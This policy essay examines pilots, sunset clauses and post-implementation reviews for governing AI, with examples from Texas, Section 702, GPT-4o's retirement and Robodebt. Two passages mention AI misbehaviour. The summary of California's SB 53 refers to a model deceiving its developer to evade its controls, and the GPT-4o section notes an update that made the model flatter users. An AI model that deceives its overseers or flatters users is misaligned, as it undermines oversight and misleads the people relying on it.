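Choosing sites at random can prevent favourable selection, but it works badly with very few sites. In numerical exercises, *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) finds that policymakers do very badly if they take results from extremely biased sites at face value, but also that a handful of randomly chosen sites has a fairly high chance of being very unrepresentative. The French researchers reduced this danger by grouping similar areas first and then drawing lots within each group. A developer could do the same with its customers, grouping them by size and technical skill.

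Random selection is easy for a consumer chatbot because software can pick the accounts. It is harder with organisations, which have to agree to take part. In China, pilot sites that the government assigned were closer to representative than sites chosen partly from volunteers. A developer can at least invite companies at random and report how many refused. If it restricts a model for fear of misuse, it shouldn't invite companies at random, but it could choose randomly among the applicants who pass its checks.

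Developers can also test under ordinary operating conditions, which may be the easiest improvement for them to make. The Kenyan trial was so informative because it included the government, which was going to run the national programme. A developer could randomly choose which of its pilot customers get help from its engineers and which get only the public instructions and the normal support line. If the agent makes twice as many serious errors in the second group, the developer knows that its engineers were preventing many such errors in the first group, and that the final release will look more like the second.

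A pilot has to saturate whole areas to detect competition between users. In the appointments example, the company could offer the agent to every patient at some clinics and to none at others. Patients in both groups would have a 10% chance of an appointment, and the apparent gain of 40 points would disappear. Offering the agent to a quarter or half of the patients at other clinics would show how much patients without it lose.

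Saturation is practical for an agent that works within one school, company or local market. It is much harder for a general chatbot, because people almost everywhere already use one, so there is no equivalent of France's untouched areas. Like any trial that assigns whole places, a saturation trial also needs many of them. Even with 235 areas, the French slides called for more evidence from a more powerful design. Saturation also exposes everyone in the chosen places, including people who never agreed to use the agent, so it is better to start with small areas and a system that has already passed tests for direct harm.

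A pilot should include a period with the level of supervision planned for full scale. If one person will eventually oversee 500 agents, a trial in which one person oversees five can't show whether that arrangement works. A developer can test it with a small group of customers by giving reviewers only as much time per agent as they would have at full scale.

A developer can rehearse a surge without putting anyone at risk by having thousands of simulated agents ask for help at once. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute but receive 110. After an hour, 600 requests will be waiting, and a new one will take six minutes to reach a person. That delay is usually acceptable for a payment but not for a car at a junction. The developer can then hire more staff, limit the number of agents, or give the agents something safer to do than wait where they are. The developer should also limit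 how quickly the fleet grows, because a rehearsal covers only the kinds of surge that somebody has imagined.

Reducing supervision in a pilot puts some people at greater risk. The second phase of Utah's plan for Doctronic, in which physicians review every renewal afterwards, deals with this fairly well. Patients experience something close to the final system, and the company still finds mistakes that its later spot checks would mostly miss.

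## Sunset clauses: permission that ends unless it is renewed

Some effects of a policy or AI system will appear only after it has spread, however carefully a government or developer designs the pilot. A sunset clause requires a new decision once there has been time to see those effects.

In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to repeal a permanent federal law or to renew one with a sunset clause. Any one of them can therefore keep a bad permanent law in force or let a good temporary one expire. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that when the First Congress debated an end date for a tax on imports, some members thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that without a date, the president or a single house could block the repeal.

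A sunset clause protects the public only if the measure that expires is the source of the danger. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. When a law restricting AI agents expires, its restrictions likewise end, whereas an agent has to stop when the company's permission to run it expires.

### Laws, agencies and single permissions

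A legislature can put an end date on a whole law, as Britain did with its emergency powers in the pandemic. If it doesn't renew the law by that date, everyone who relied on the law loses it at once, and only the legislature can bring it back.

Texas sets end dates for its state agencies. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that an agency closes on its end date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. Before each end date, the commission, which has its own staff, asks whether the state still needs the agency, and then how the agency could work better.

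A regulator can also put an end date on a single permission, such as Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic. One office can renew such an agreement without involving the legislature, and a lapse affects only one company and its customers. This makes expiry much easier to use, but the office can also easily renew a permission without reviewing it closely.

### The case for temporary laws, and the doubts

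The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in 1787, arguing that it would make legislators reconsider the army regularly and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen adds that lawmakers who face a newly recognised risk, such as terrorism after 2001, know little at first and learn more later. A temporary law sets a time for using what they have learned and makes them less likely to be stuck with a decision they made while frightened. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws should be the norm in some policy areas, especially where a risk is new.

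Gersen also raises doubts about temporary laws. Legislators may pass them more readily because they are temporary, then examine them less closely at renewal. Every expiry also gives organised interests a new chance to lobby and legislators a new chance to demand something from them. James Madison made a similar objection to Thomas Jefferson's idea that every law should expire after 19 years.

A legislature that dislikes a law enough doesn't need a sunset clause to repeal it. Congress passed a bankruptcy law in 1800 that was meant to last five years and repealed it after three. It repealed the next one, passed in 1841, within two years, although that law had no end date. A sunset clause therefore matters most for laws that work badly without making many people angry.

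Kysar (2011) is more sceptical than Gersen and argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. This seems right for a clause that contains only a date, since a date produces no evidence. Sofia Ranchordás has studied sunset clauses together with experimental laws, which governments try for a limited time to learn from them. One objection to both is that people can't plan around a law that may disappear. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, which gives people more certainty in the long run. But Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, warns that many such experiments are too poorly designed to show what the rule did. Legislators then have little more evidence at the expiry date than they had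 at the start.

Temporary powers can be renewed with little scrutiny, as Britain's pandemic law shows. In September 2020 the House of Commons had 90 minutes to debate whether to keep the law's temporary powers, and could only accept or reject them as a whole. It accepted them by 330 votes to 24. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which has studied sunset clauses in emergency laws, considers the quality of such reviews central to whether the clauses work.

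### What Texas has abolished

Texas has run the most systematic version of this idea since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, which led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright (roughly 7% of reviews) and another 54 while moving or merging their work (roughly 9%). The agency survived in the other 84% or so. These shares are approximate because the state has reviewed many agencies more than once, and a few of the bodies it reviews, such as river authorities, can't be abolished this way.

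Most surviving agencies did not get a routine renewal, though. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted about 80% of the commission's recommendations. *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2007) reports that the state continued 14 agencies that year, abolished one, and abolished another but transferred its work. It gave a further agency only two more years so that the commission could keep reviewing it.

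The Texas process works fairly well because the evaluation starts long before the deadline. For the 2027 legislative session, agencies had to submit self-evaluations by September 2025. The commission's staff then write a public report on each agency, and the commission holds a hearing before it votes. By its own estimate, the commission has returned $17 for every dollar the state spends on it.

A proper review can still miss a great deal. Texas continued its Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2007. At the agency's next review, in 2018–19, reviewers found that the state was still regulating alcohol under laws that had hardly changed since 1935, even though Texas had been reviewing its agencies for four decades. The legislature then cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36.

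The threat of abolition also weakens when people can't do without the agency. In 2019 the legislature ended its session without agreeing on a bill to continue the board that licenses plumbers. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open by executive order, arguing that Texas needed plumbers to recover from Hurricane Harvey. An abolished agency normally has up to a year to wind down, which gives the state time to arrange a replacement. In 2025, for example, the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire and gave its work to another agency.

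### Section 702 and its 2026 expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and Congress has argued for years about whether officials should need a warrant to search for the Americans' messages.

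Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and set a new date at each renewal. Congress has generally used these renewals to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The 2012 renewal left the law essentially unchanged. In 2018 Congress required a court order for a narrow set of FBI searches, and in 2024 it made 56 changes and extended the law by only two years. Two of the three long renewals brought substantial revisions, which is a good record for a sunset clause.

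But the changes didn't produce evidence that both sides accepted. Congress had ordered a second review of the law without deciding what the review would examine. As the next deadline approached, CyberScoop (2026) reported that supporters and critics couldn't agree on what the figures since 2024 showed.

With the dispute over privacy unresolved, Congress postponed the deadline twice in April 2026, first by ten days and then until June. The House had passed a three-year renewal the day before the second postponement, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) describes how the two sides then moved towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. In early June President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence.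 Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, last-minute attempts at an extension failed, and Section 702 expired on 12 June.

Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because existing court orders stay valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the last orders expire on 17 March 2027. After that, agencies will generally have to make a separate case to a court for each target. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

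This long tail made the expiry safer but took away much of the pressure to decide. By late November the law was still expired. Starks (2026) reported in *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, while advocacy groups were asking leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill. The groups have a point, because members can't easily reject one part of a huge bill that Congress passes every year, so the renewal would get little of the attention that the end date was supposed to secure.

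### A useful law caught in a deadlock

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government. It expired at the end of September 2025, although it has support in both parties and a House committee had voted unanimously to renew it until 2035.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) traces the deadlock to Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That may be a worthwhile rule, but it has little to do with sharing warnings about cyberattacks. The end date gave Paul much more leverage than a permanent law would have, because he only had to prevent a vote.

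Congress has since revived the law for short periods in spending bills. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035 through the defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

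The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. That loss is hard to measure because there is no record of the warnings companies didn't send. Daniel also wants the law updated for AI, for instance to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. An approaching end date should be a good occasion to update the law, but Congress has instead repeatedly extended the old text for a few months.

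These cases are too few to give a general rate, but they differ consistently. Texas evaluates its agencies before nearly every expiry because a permanent staff is required to do it. Congress substantially revised Section 702 at two of three long renewals, but has so far given the cybersecurity law only routine extensions. The short extensions of both laws gave Congress more time but involved little evaluation.

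### When the review is late

The choice of default matters most when reviewers fall behind. Suppose a regulator has given 100 AI systems permission to operate for a year. Ten are harmful, but nobody knows which. The regulator finishes only 60% of its reviews on time. For simplicity, assume that every finished review is correct, and that harmful and sound systems are equally likely to be reviewed late.

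The 60 finished reviews stop six harmful systems and clear 54 sound ones. The other 40 systems, four harmful and 36 sound, still have no decision at the end of the year.

| Rule for the 40 late cases | Harmful systems still running | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Permission continues by default | 4 | 0 |
| Permission lapses by default | 0 | 36 |

Let *H* be the harm that one harmful system does while it waits for its review, and *B* the benefit that one sound system provides in the same time. Lapsing is the better default if 4*H* is greater than 36*B*, which means that a harmful system must do more than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. If *h* is the share of harmful systems, the general condition is:

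*H*/*B* > (1 − *h*)/*h*

The share of reviews done on time isn't in this formula. Finishing 90% of them would leave one harmful and nine sound systems waiting, so the choice of default would matter less, but the ratio would still be nine. The ratio depends heavily on the share of harmful systems, and would be 99 if only one in 100 were harmful. Letting permission lapse by default therefore makes sense for systems that could do severe harm, such as an agent with access to a power grid, but is hard to justify for one that sorts holiday photographs.

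The default also affects how many reviews finish on time. A company has little reason to hurry with its evidence unless a delay would end its permission. But some delays happen because the regulator is short of staff, which the company can't control. American administrative law deals with this by keeping many federal licences valid past their end date if the holder applied for renewal on time. This rule is fair to the makers of the 36 sound systems, but it also keeps the four harmful systems running if their makers applied on time.

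A regulator could instead review the most dangerous systems first. If it can identify them even roughly, fewer than four harmful systems will be among the late cases. It should also publish how many permissions it renewed without a finished review. Otherwise, a regulator facing complaints from 36 companies may extend all their permissions for six months, so that in practice none lapse by default.

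### End dates in American AI policy

Utah's AI programme has end dates at two levels. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, created the office that supervises Doctronic and required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI. The Act was due to expire after one year, but in 2025 legislators extended it to July 2027. They also used the renewal to limit the disclosure duty mainly to customers who ask and to high-risk conversations, such as those about health or money, although one year was too short to learn much about how disclosure affected customers.

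Agreements made under the Act have their own expiry dates. If the office extended Doctronic's agreement by a full year from October 2026, it would run past July 2027, so legislators may have to decide about the programme before its best-known pilot has finished. If they did nothing, Utah would lose both the programme and the disclosure duty, which protects consumers. It would be better to let the experimental waivers lapse by default and keep the disclosure duty until legislators repeal it.

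Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, created a sandbox in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it. The department has its own expiry date, and the legislature changed its board after a sunset review in 2025. Texas's sunset reviewers now ask every agency whether it uses AI, how it oversees that use, and what effect the AI has on its work. Having reviewers whose job is to ask about AI at regular intervals is probably more valuable than the end date on any one permit, but because the review cycle is 12 years, the answers will often come very late.

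The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, which agencies could renew up to a total of ten years. Each renewal could involve a real evaluation or just a signature. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires a new assessment for some extensions. When an outside body has to certify a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the company needs to have the system reassessed to extend it.

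All of these periods are long compared with the time a model stays in use. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later. A 36-month permit for a service built on GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have expired more than a year after the model was removed.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed most older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were upset because they had built their work around GPT-4o, missed its warmth, or had come to treat it as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that removing models so suddenly was a mistake and promised "plenty of notice" before OpenAI retired any in future.

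On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Two weeks is hard to call "plenty of notice", and users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many had wanted to keep the model, because free users had not got it back in August and paying users had to select it themselves.

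This is good evidence that people who depend on an AI system will resist losing it and can win, though it isn't a direct test of a sunset clause, because a company was deciding about its own product and had set no end date in advance. If a regulator's permission for GPT-4o had run out in August 2025, the regulator would have faced the same protests, probably with OpenAI on the users' side. The people an expiry protects are much less likely to write to the regulator, since most of them don't know that it protects them.

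The protests don't show that GPT-4o was good for its users either. An update in April 2025 made the model flattering, and flattery may attract unusually loyal users. But losing a companion overnight can hurt someone even if relying on it was a bad idea. The regulator has to consider both the harm of relying on a model and the harm of losing it, which is a reason to plan its withdrawal before people become attached.

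The differences between August and February suggest how to do that. In February, OpenAI gave a date, though at short notice, and most users had already moved to newer models. A regulator could also require companies to show users the end date when they sign up, let them export their conversations, and stop accepting new users a few months before existing users lose access. Closing sign-ups early would keep the number of dependent people from growing as the date approaches.

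### What should expire when the model keeps changing

A permission for an AI agent could be tied to the model, the use or the level of autonomy, meaning how much the agent may do without a person's approval.

Tying an expiring permission to the model is precise, because a regulator can name the exact version. But suppose the developer updates the model every month and a review takes three months. If each update needs a new permission, the developer must run either a version several months old, which may lack security fixes, or one that nobody has reviewed. If the permission covers a whole family of models, the system may change almost completely while its name stays the same. Tying the permission to the model makes most sense for dangerous capabilities that depend little on the customer, such as help with designing weapons.

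Permission tied to a use, such as renewing prescriptions, can continue through routine updates, so the regulator can compare a full year of results with what patients would otherwise have got. But those results may come from 12 different versions of the system. The European Act therefore requires a new assessment after a substantial change, unless the company planned and documented the change in its original assessment. That is a sensible compromise for a system with one purpose, but the uses of a general-purpose assistant would change faster than a regulator could list them.

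For most agents, autonomy seems to be the best permission to put an end date on, because the system can keep running after it expires. An agent that may send payments by itself would go back to proposing them, and a person would approve each one until the company won a renewal. The end of Section 702 will work similarly, since agencies will be able to keep watching foreign targets but will need approval for each. In the example with 100 systems, the 36 sound ones would slow down but keep running, and someone would check the four harmful ones. Customers would also have less reason to protest.

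The fallback requires people to check the agents' actions. If each of the 40 late systems takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, the companies would need about 333 hours of checking a day, or more than 40 full-time staff. A company that dismissed its staff when it installed the agent couldn't do this checking, so the lapse would amount to a shutdown. The regulator could grant the original permission only to companies that are able to run the agent with human approval, and test that ability for a day or two each year.

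A date alone will also miss changes that happen between renewals. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes clauses that end a law on a date from clauses that end it when some condition is met, and sorts the conditional ones mainly by how much legal certainty they give. Legal certainty is a useful test for AI permissions too. A condition such as "when the model becomes significantly more capable" would cause frequent disputes. A company and its regulator can agree much more easily on whether the agent has a new underlying model, a new tool or ten times as many users. The permission could end after 12 months or on any of those events, whichever came first. Small updates could be allowed as long as the company logged each one and reran a fixed set of tests.

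## Post-implementation review: checking what happened after adoption

Unlike a sunset clause, a duty to review a law leaves the law in force even if nobody does the review. The duty is therefore useful only if officials do the review and act on its findings, and British departments have often failed to do either.

Since 2015, British ministers who make regulations affecting business have had to include a review clause or publish a reason for leaving it out. The department must normally complete the first review within five years and repeat it every five years after that. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent advisory body, judges whether reviews of the costlier rules are fit for purpose.

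### What a review involves

Officials should start planning a review before a rule exists. According to the government's *Supplementary Guide*, they should write down the rule's aims and expected costs when they propose it, and collect baseline figures before it takes effect. Afterwards they should keep collecting the same figures and ask the people affected about anything the figures don't cover.

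The Department for Transport replaced the payment booths at the Dartford Crossing, a busy toll road across the Thames, with payment online, by phone or by post. It chose the data for its review while it was still assessing the plan, and collected some before the change. The Regulatory Policy Committee, in *Post Implementation Reviews* (2019), considered this good practice because the department could then estimate what would have happened if the booths had stayed.

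Reviewers next compare the actual costs and benefits with the forecast. When the government reformed its protection scheme for package holidays in 2012, it expected a £2.50 charge on travel companies to fall after two years. The charge stayed the same because the fund it paid into had started with a deficit and faced higher risks than expected. The committee judged the first version of the review not fit for purpose because it didn't explain this clearly, and changed its judgment once the department did.

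Totals can hide errors in a forecast. A review of the rules for selling vehicle registration marks found that ending a telesales contract had saved nearly £1 million a year, more than the £847,000 forecast. The other savings fell well short of their forecast, but the review combined all the savings, which partly concealed the shortfall.

Reviews also look for unintended consequences. One found that automatic enrolment in workplace pensions had enrolled offshore workers who could not opt out in time because their internet connections were too poor. Another found that new medical standards for drivers with diabetes had banned some people from driving for at least a year because they had attacks of low blood sugar in their sleep, although they posed little risk on the road. The licensing agency recommended a ban of three to six months instead.

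The department had not set clear aims for the diabetes rule, so it struggled to judge whether the rule had worked. Its review did not properly assess road safety, but it still found the unjustified bans. A poor baseline seems to hinder judging whether a rule works more than it hinders finding harms that people can describe for themselves.

Finally, the department decides whether to keep, amend, remove or replace the rule. About a third of reviews recommend a change, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024). Some of these changes broaden a rule that works, as when the review of compulsory microchipping for dogs recommended extending the requirement to cats.

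### How many reviews departments complete

In 2021 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reported that departments were completing only 40% of reviews on time. In April 2025 it began naming the worst-performing departments. Its *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) counted 85 overdue reviews, over 40% of them at the Department for Transport.

By December 2025 the backlog had fallen to 47. The league table probably helped, since the committee had complained for years without much result, but the committee also wrote to the heads of eight departments at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. The backlog stayed at 47 until May 2026. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026), Stephen Gibson, who chairs the committee, puts it at 40 in November.

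The backlog has been slow to fall because new reviews keep becoming overdue. The Department for Transport had nine overdue in May and completed seven of them, but missed the deadline for four more, so it still had six overdue in November. These figures don't give a completion rate because they leave out how many reviews departments finished on time.

The environment department shows that a large backlog is not inevitable. The Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog, once found that the department had missed or been late with all 49 of the reviews then due, out of 56 required, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*. By November 2026 the department was up to date.

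Even completed reviews can be poor. The committee says it has seen "very few" that compare actual costs and benefits with the forecast, which is the main thing a review can do that an opinion survey can't. *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2024) notes that Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2016 that departments rarely monitored the effects of their regulatory decisions.

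Most other rich countries require less. Over 80% of OECD members systematically assess the likely impact of new rules, but fewer than a third have systematic requirements to evaluate rules afterwards, according to the OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2025*. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 14 of 38 countries had no requirement to evaluate their primary laws. The average score for evaluating them was 1.34 out of 4, up from 0.89 ten years earlier.

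The European Union has a stronger system, but its legislators make limited use of it. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined 34 recent laws and found review clauses in 32. These clauses were often unclear about what the European Commission had to examine, and nine of the laws had no clause requiring member states to collect data. The Commission sent its reviews to the European Parliament and the Council, which seldom responded to the Commission directly.

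### Why departments skip reviews

Some reviews are hard because nobody prepared for them. Officials who start planning in year four can't go back and collect a baseline. Gibson and Kenche report that the committee rated more than one in five monitoring and evaluation plans as weak or very weak.

Reviews can also lack an owner. After five years, the minister and many of the officials who wrote the rule may have moved on, and their successors have new policies to launch. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) says that the committee has seen many well-supported recommendations lead to no action. The committee wants every recommendation to have a named person or team responsible for it, a timetable and a way to track progress.

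A department faces only minor consequences for missing the deadline. In November 2026, Gibson responded to three of the departments with overdue reviews by promising another letter to their most senior official. A review can also embarrass a department by exposing its mistakes, so a busy minister may prefer a late review to a prompt one.

In Australia, departments complete close to 100% of required reviews. Gibson and Kenche attribute this to pressure from the prime minister on colleagues who are late, although their source is a conversation with the official who runs the system. Australia also requires reviews for a narrower set of rules, mainly those with a substantial or widespread effect on the economy. A short list is easier to finish, but requiring fewer reviews may be a better use of officials' time than requiring many that they never start.

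### Robodebt

Australia's record on reviews did not prevent Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government presented the scheme as an administrative change that needed no new law, and it had many warnings that this was wrong.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Robodebt took their annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the average with what they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The system would treat the A$13,000 assigned to those fortnights as undeclared income, and the person would have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

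The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It traced the first legal warning to late 2014, when lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

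Further warnings came once the scheme was running. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government kept using the method and did not appeal, though an appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and published a report that April, but the Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, drafted an opinion that the scheme was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised.

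After the Solicitor-General advised that relying on averaging alone was unlawful, the government stopped the practice in November 2019, almost five years after the first warning. By then, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The government had forecast that the scheme would save more than A$4.7 billion, but the Commission's figures show that it spent about A$565 million more than it saved.

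A five-year review would have come after the scheme had ended, and an earlier one might not have helped, because the information kept going to people who had promised the savings or would have had to admit a mistake. Merton's "immediacy of interest" describes their position well. A warning needs to reach someone who can stop the scheme and has no stake in its success. The Commission recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. This would help if the body could also make departments respond.

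### Incident reports for AI

AI laws rely more on incident reports than on scheduled reviews. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

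The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over the model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

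New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law has applied throughout 2026, but the state keeps individual reports confidential and does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027, so there is no official public count of reports.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for the uses it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

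In practice, neither article takes effect until the rules on high-risk systems do, and the EU postponed those rules in the same reform that delayed its sandbox deadline. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 55 already separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

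If a government used an AI agent to run a scheme like Robodebt, California's law would probably not require a report, because hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts don't make a single catastrophic incident. The European rules fit much better, since their list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. But the provider reports only once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that sincerely believed the debts were lawful would see nothing to report, and if it had doubts, it would have a commercial reason not to raise them against a good customer.

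Many slow harms would fall outside all of these laws. If a chatbot's advice caused one extra death a year for every ten million users, it would cause 80 deaths a year among 800 million users, more than California's threshold of 50. But the deaths would happen separately, probably with different doctors and no obvious connection to the chatbot. Similarly, pupils might learn a little less, workers might lose a skill because an agent now does the task, and people might gradually see less of their friends. Each of these harms would show up only as a difference between groups, so nobody would have an incident to report.

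Incident reports are still useful because they can reveal a dangerous fault within days, far sooner than any review. California must also let members of the public report incidents, so reports can come from outside the company.

### Developers' post-mortems

A post-mortem is an account of what went wrong, why, and what the organisation will change. Software engineers have long written them after service failures, and AI developers now publish some of theirs, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users.

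Anthropic published a postmortem in September 2025, after users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers had got worse. It had found three faults. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer documents, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said its evaluations had not detected the decline users described, and that its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, had made the faults harder to find. It promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service.

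This is more candid and more technically useful than many government reviews, and it came within weeks. But companies write a post-mortem only after somebody notices a failure, so a release that seems to have gone well doesn't get one, even if it is slowly harming people. The company also chooses which failures to write about, though a public complaint makes it harder to stay quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic explained how their systems had failed, but neither measured what happened to the people who had relied on the answers.

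A government review compares results with the aims written down at the start, which is difficult to do for a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers document intended uses unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses of a system. A developer could at least publish a few forecasts with each release, such as how often people will use the model for medical questions and how often its answers will be dangerous, then report the actual figures six months later. A large gap between forecast and result would be informative even if no disaster had followed.

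### When the review takes longer than the model lasts

A 12-month study that began when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 would end at least two versions later, since Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

The models also become more capable during the study. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Over a period of *t* months, it therefore grows by a factor of:

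2^(*t*/3.6)

A 12-month trial would span about 3.33 doublings, a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task models can manage. The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so by the end of the trial they would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

| Time from release to decision | Growth in task length if the trend holds |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
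| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 3 years | about 1,000 times |
| 5 years | about 100,000 times |

The last two rows show how badly the usual timetables for reviewing laws fit AI. They are not forecasts, since few trends this steep last for years. Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials should normally collect data for three years before an evaluation, and the British deadline is five years. Even if the doubling time were twice as long, task length would still roughly triple during a 12-month trial.

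An old study can still be useful after a tenfold increase in task length, which doesn't make a model ten times as harmful. A finding that teenagers confide in chatbots late at night may hold for several generations of models, but one that an agent rarely makes a serious mistake will go out of date much sooner, because people will give a more capable agent longer jobs and check it less often.

Shortening the review creates another problem. Gibson and Kenche warn that an early review may examine only how well officials introduced a policy, because its effects take longer to emerge. They add that a premature evaluation can be worse than none if it uses up resources and delays a better one. A two-month review of an AI tutor could show whether pupils had logged in, but probably not whether they would pass their exams.

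### Reviewing the use instead of the model

Like the end of a permission, a review could be triggered by a change in the system, such as a doubling of METR's task length or a tenfold increase in users. On the current trend, task length doubles every 3.6 months, so if each review took six months, the next would start before the last had finished. A tenfold increase in task length would be a more practical trigger, because it would happen about once a year. Usage is probably a better trigger than capability, because more users mean more people at risk even if the model stays the same.

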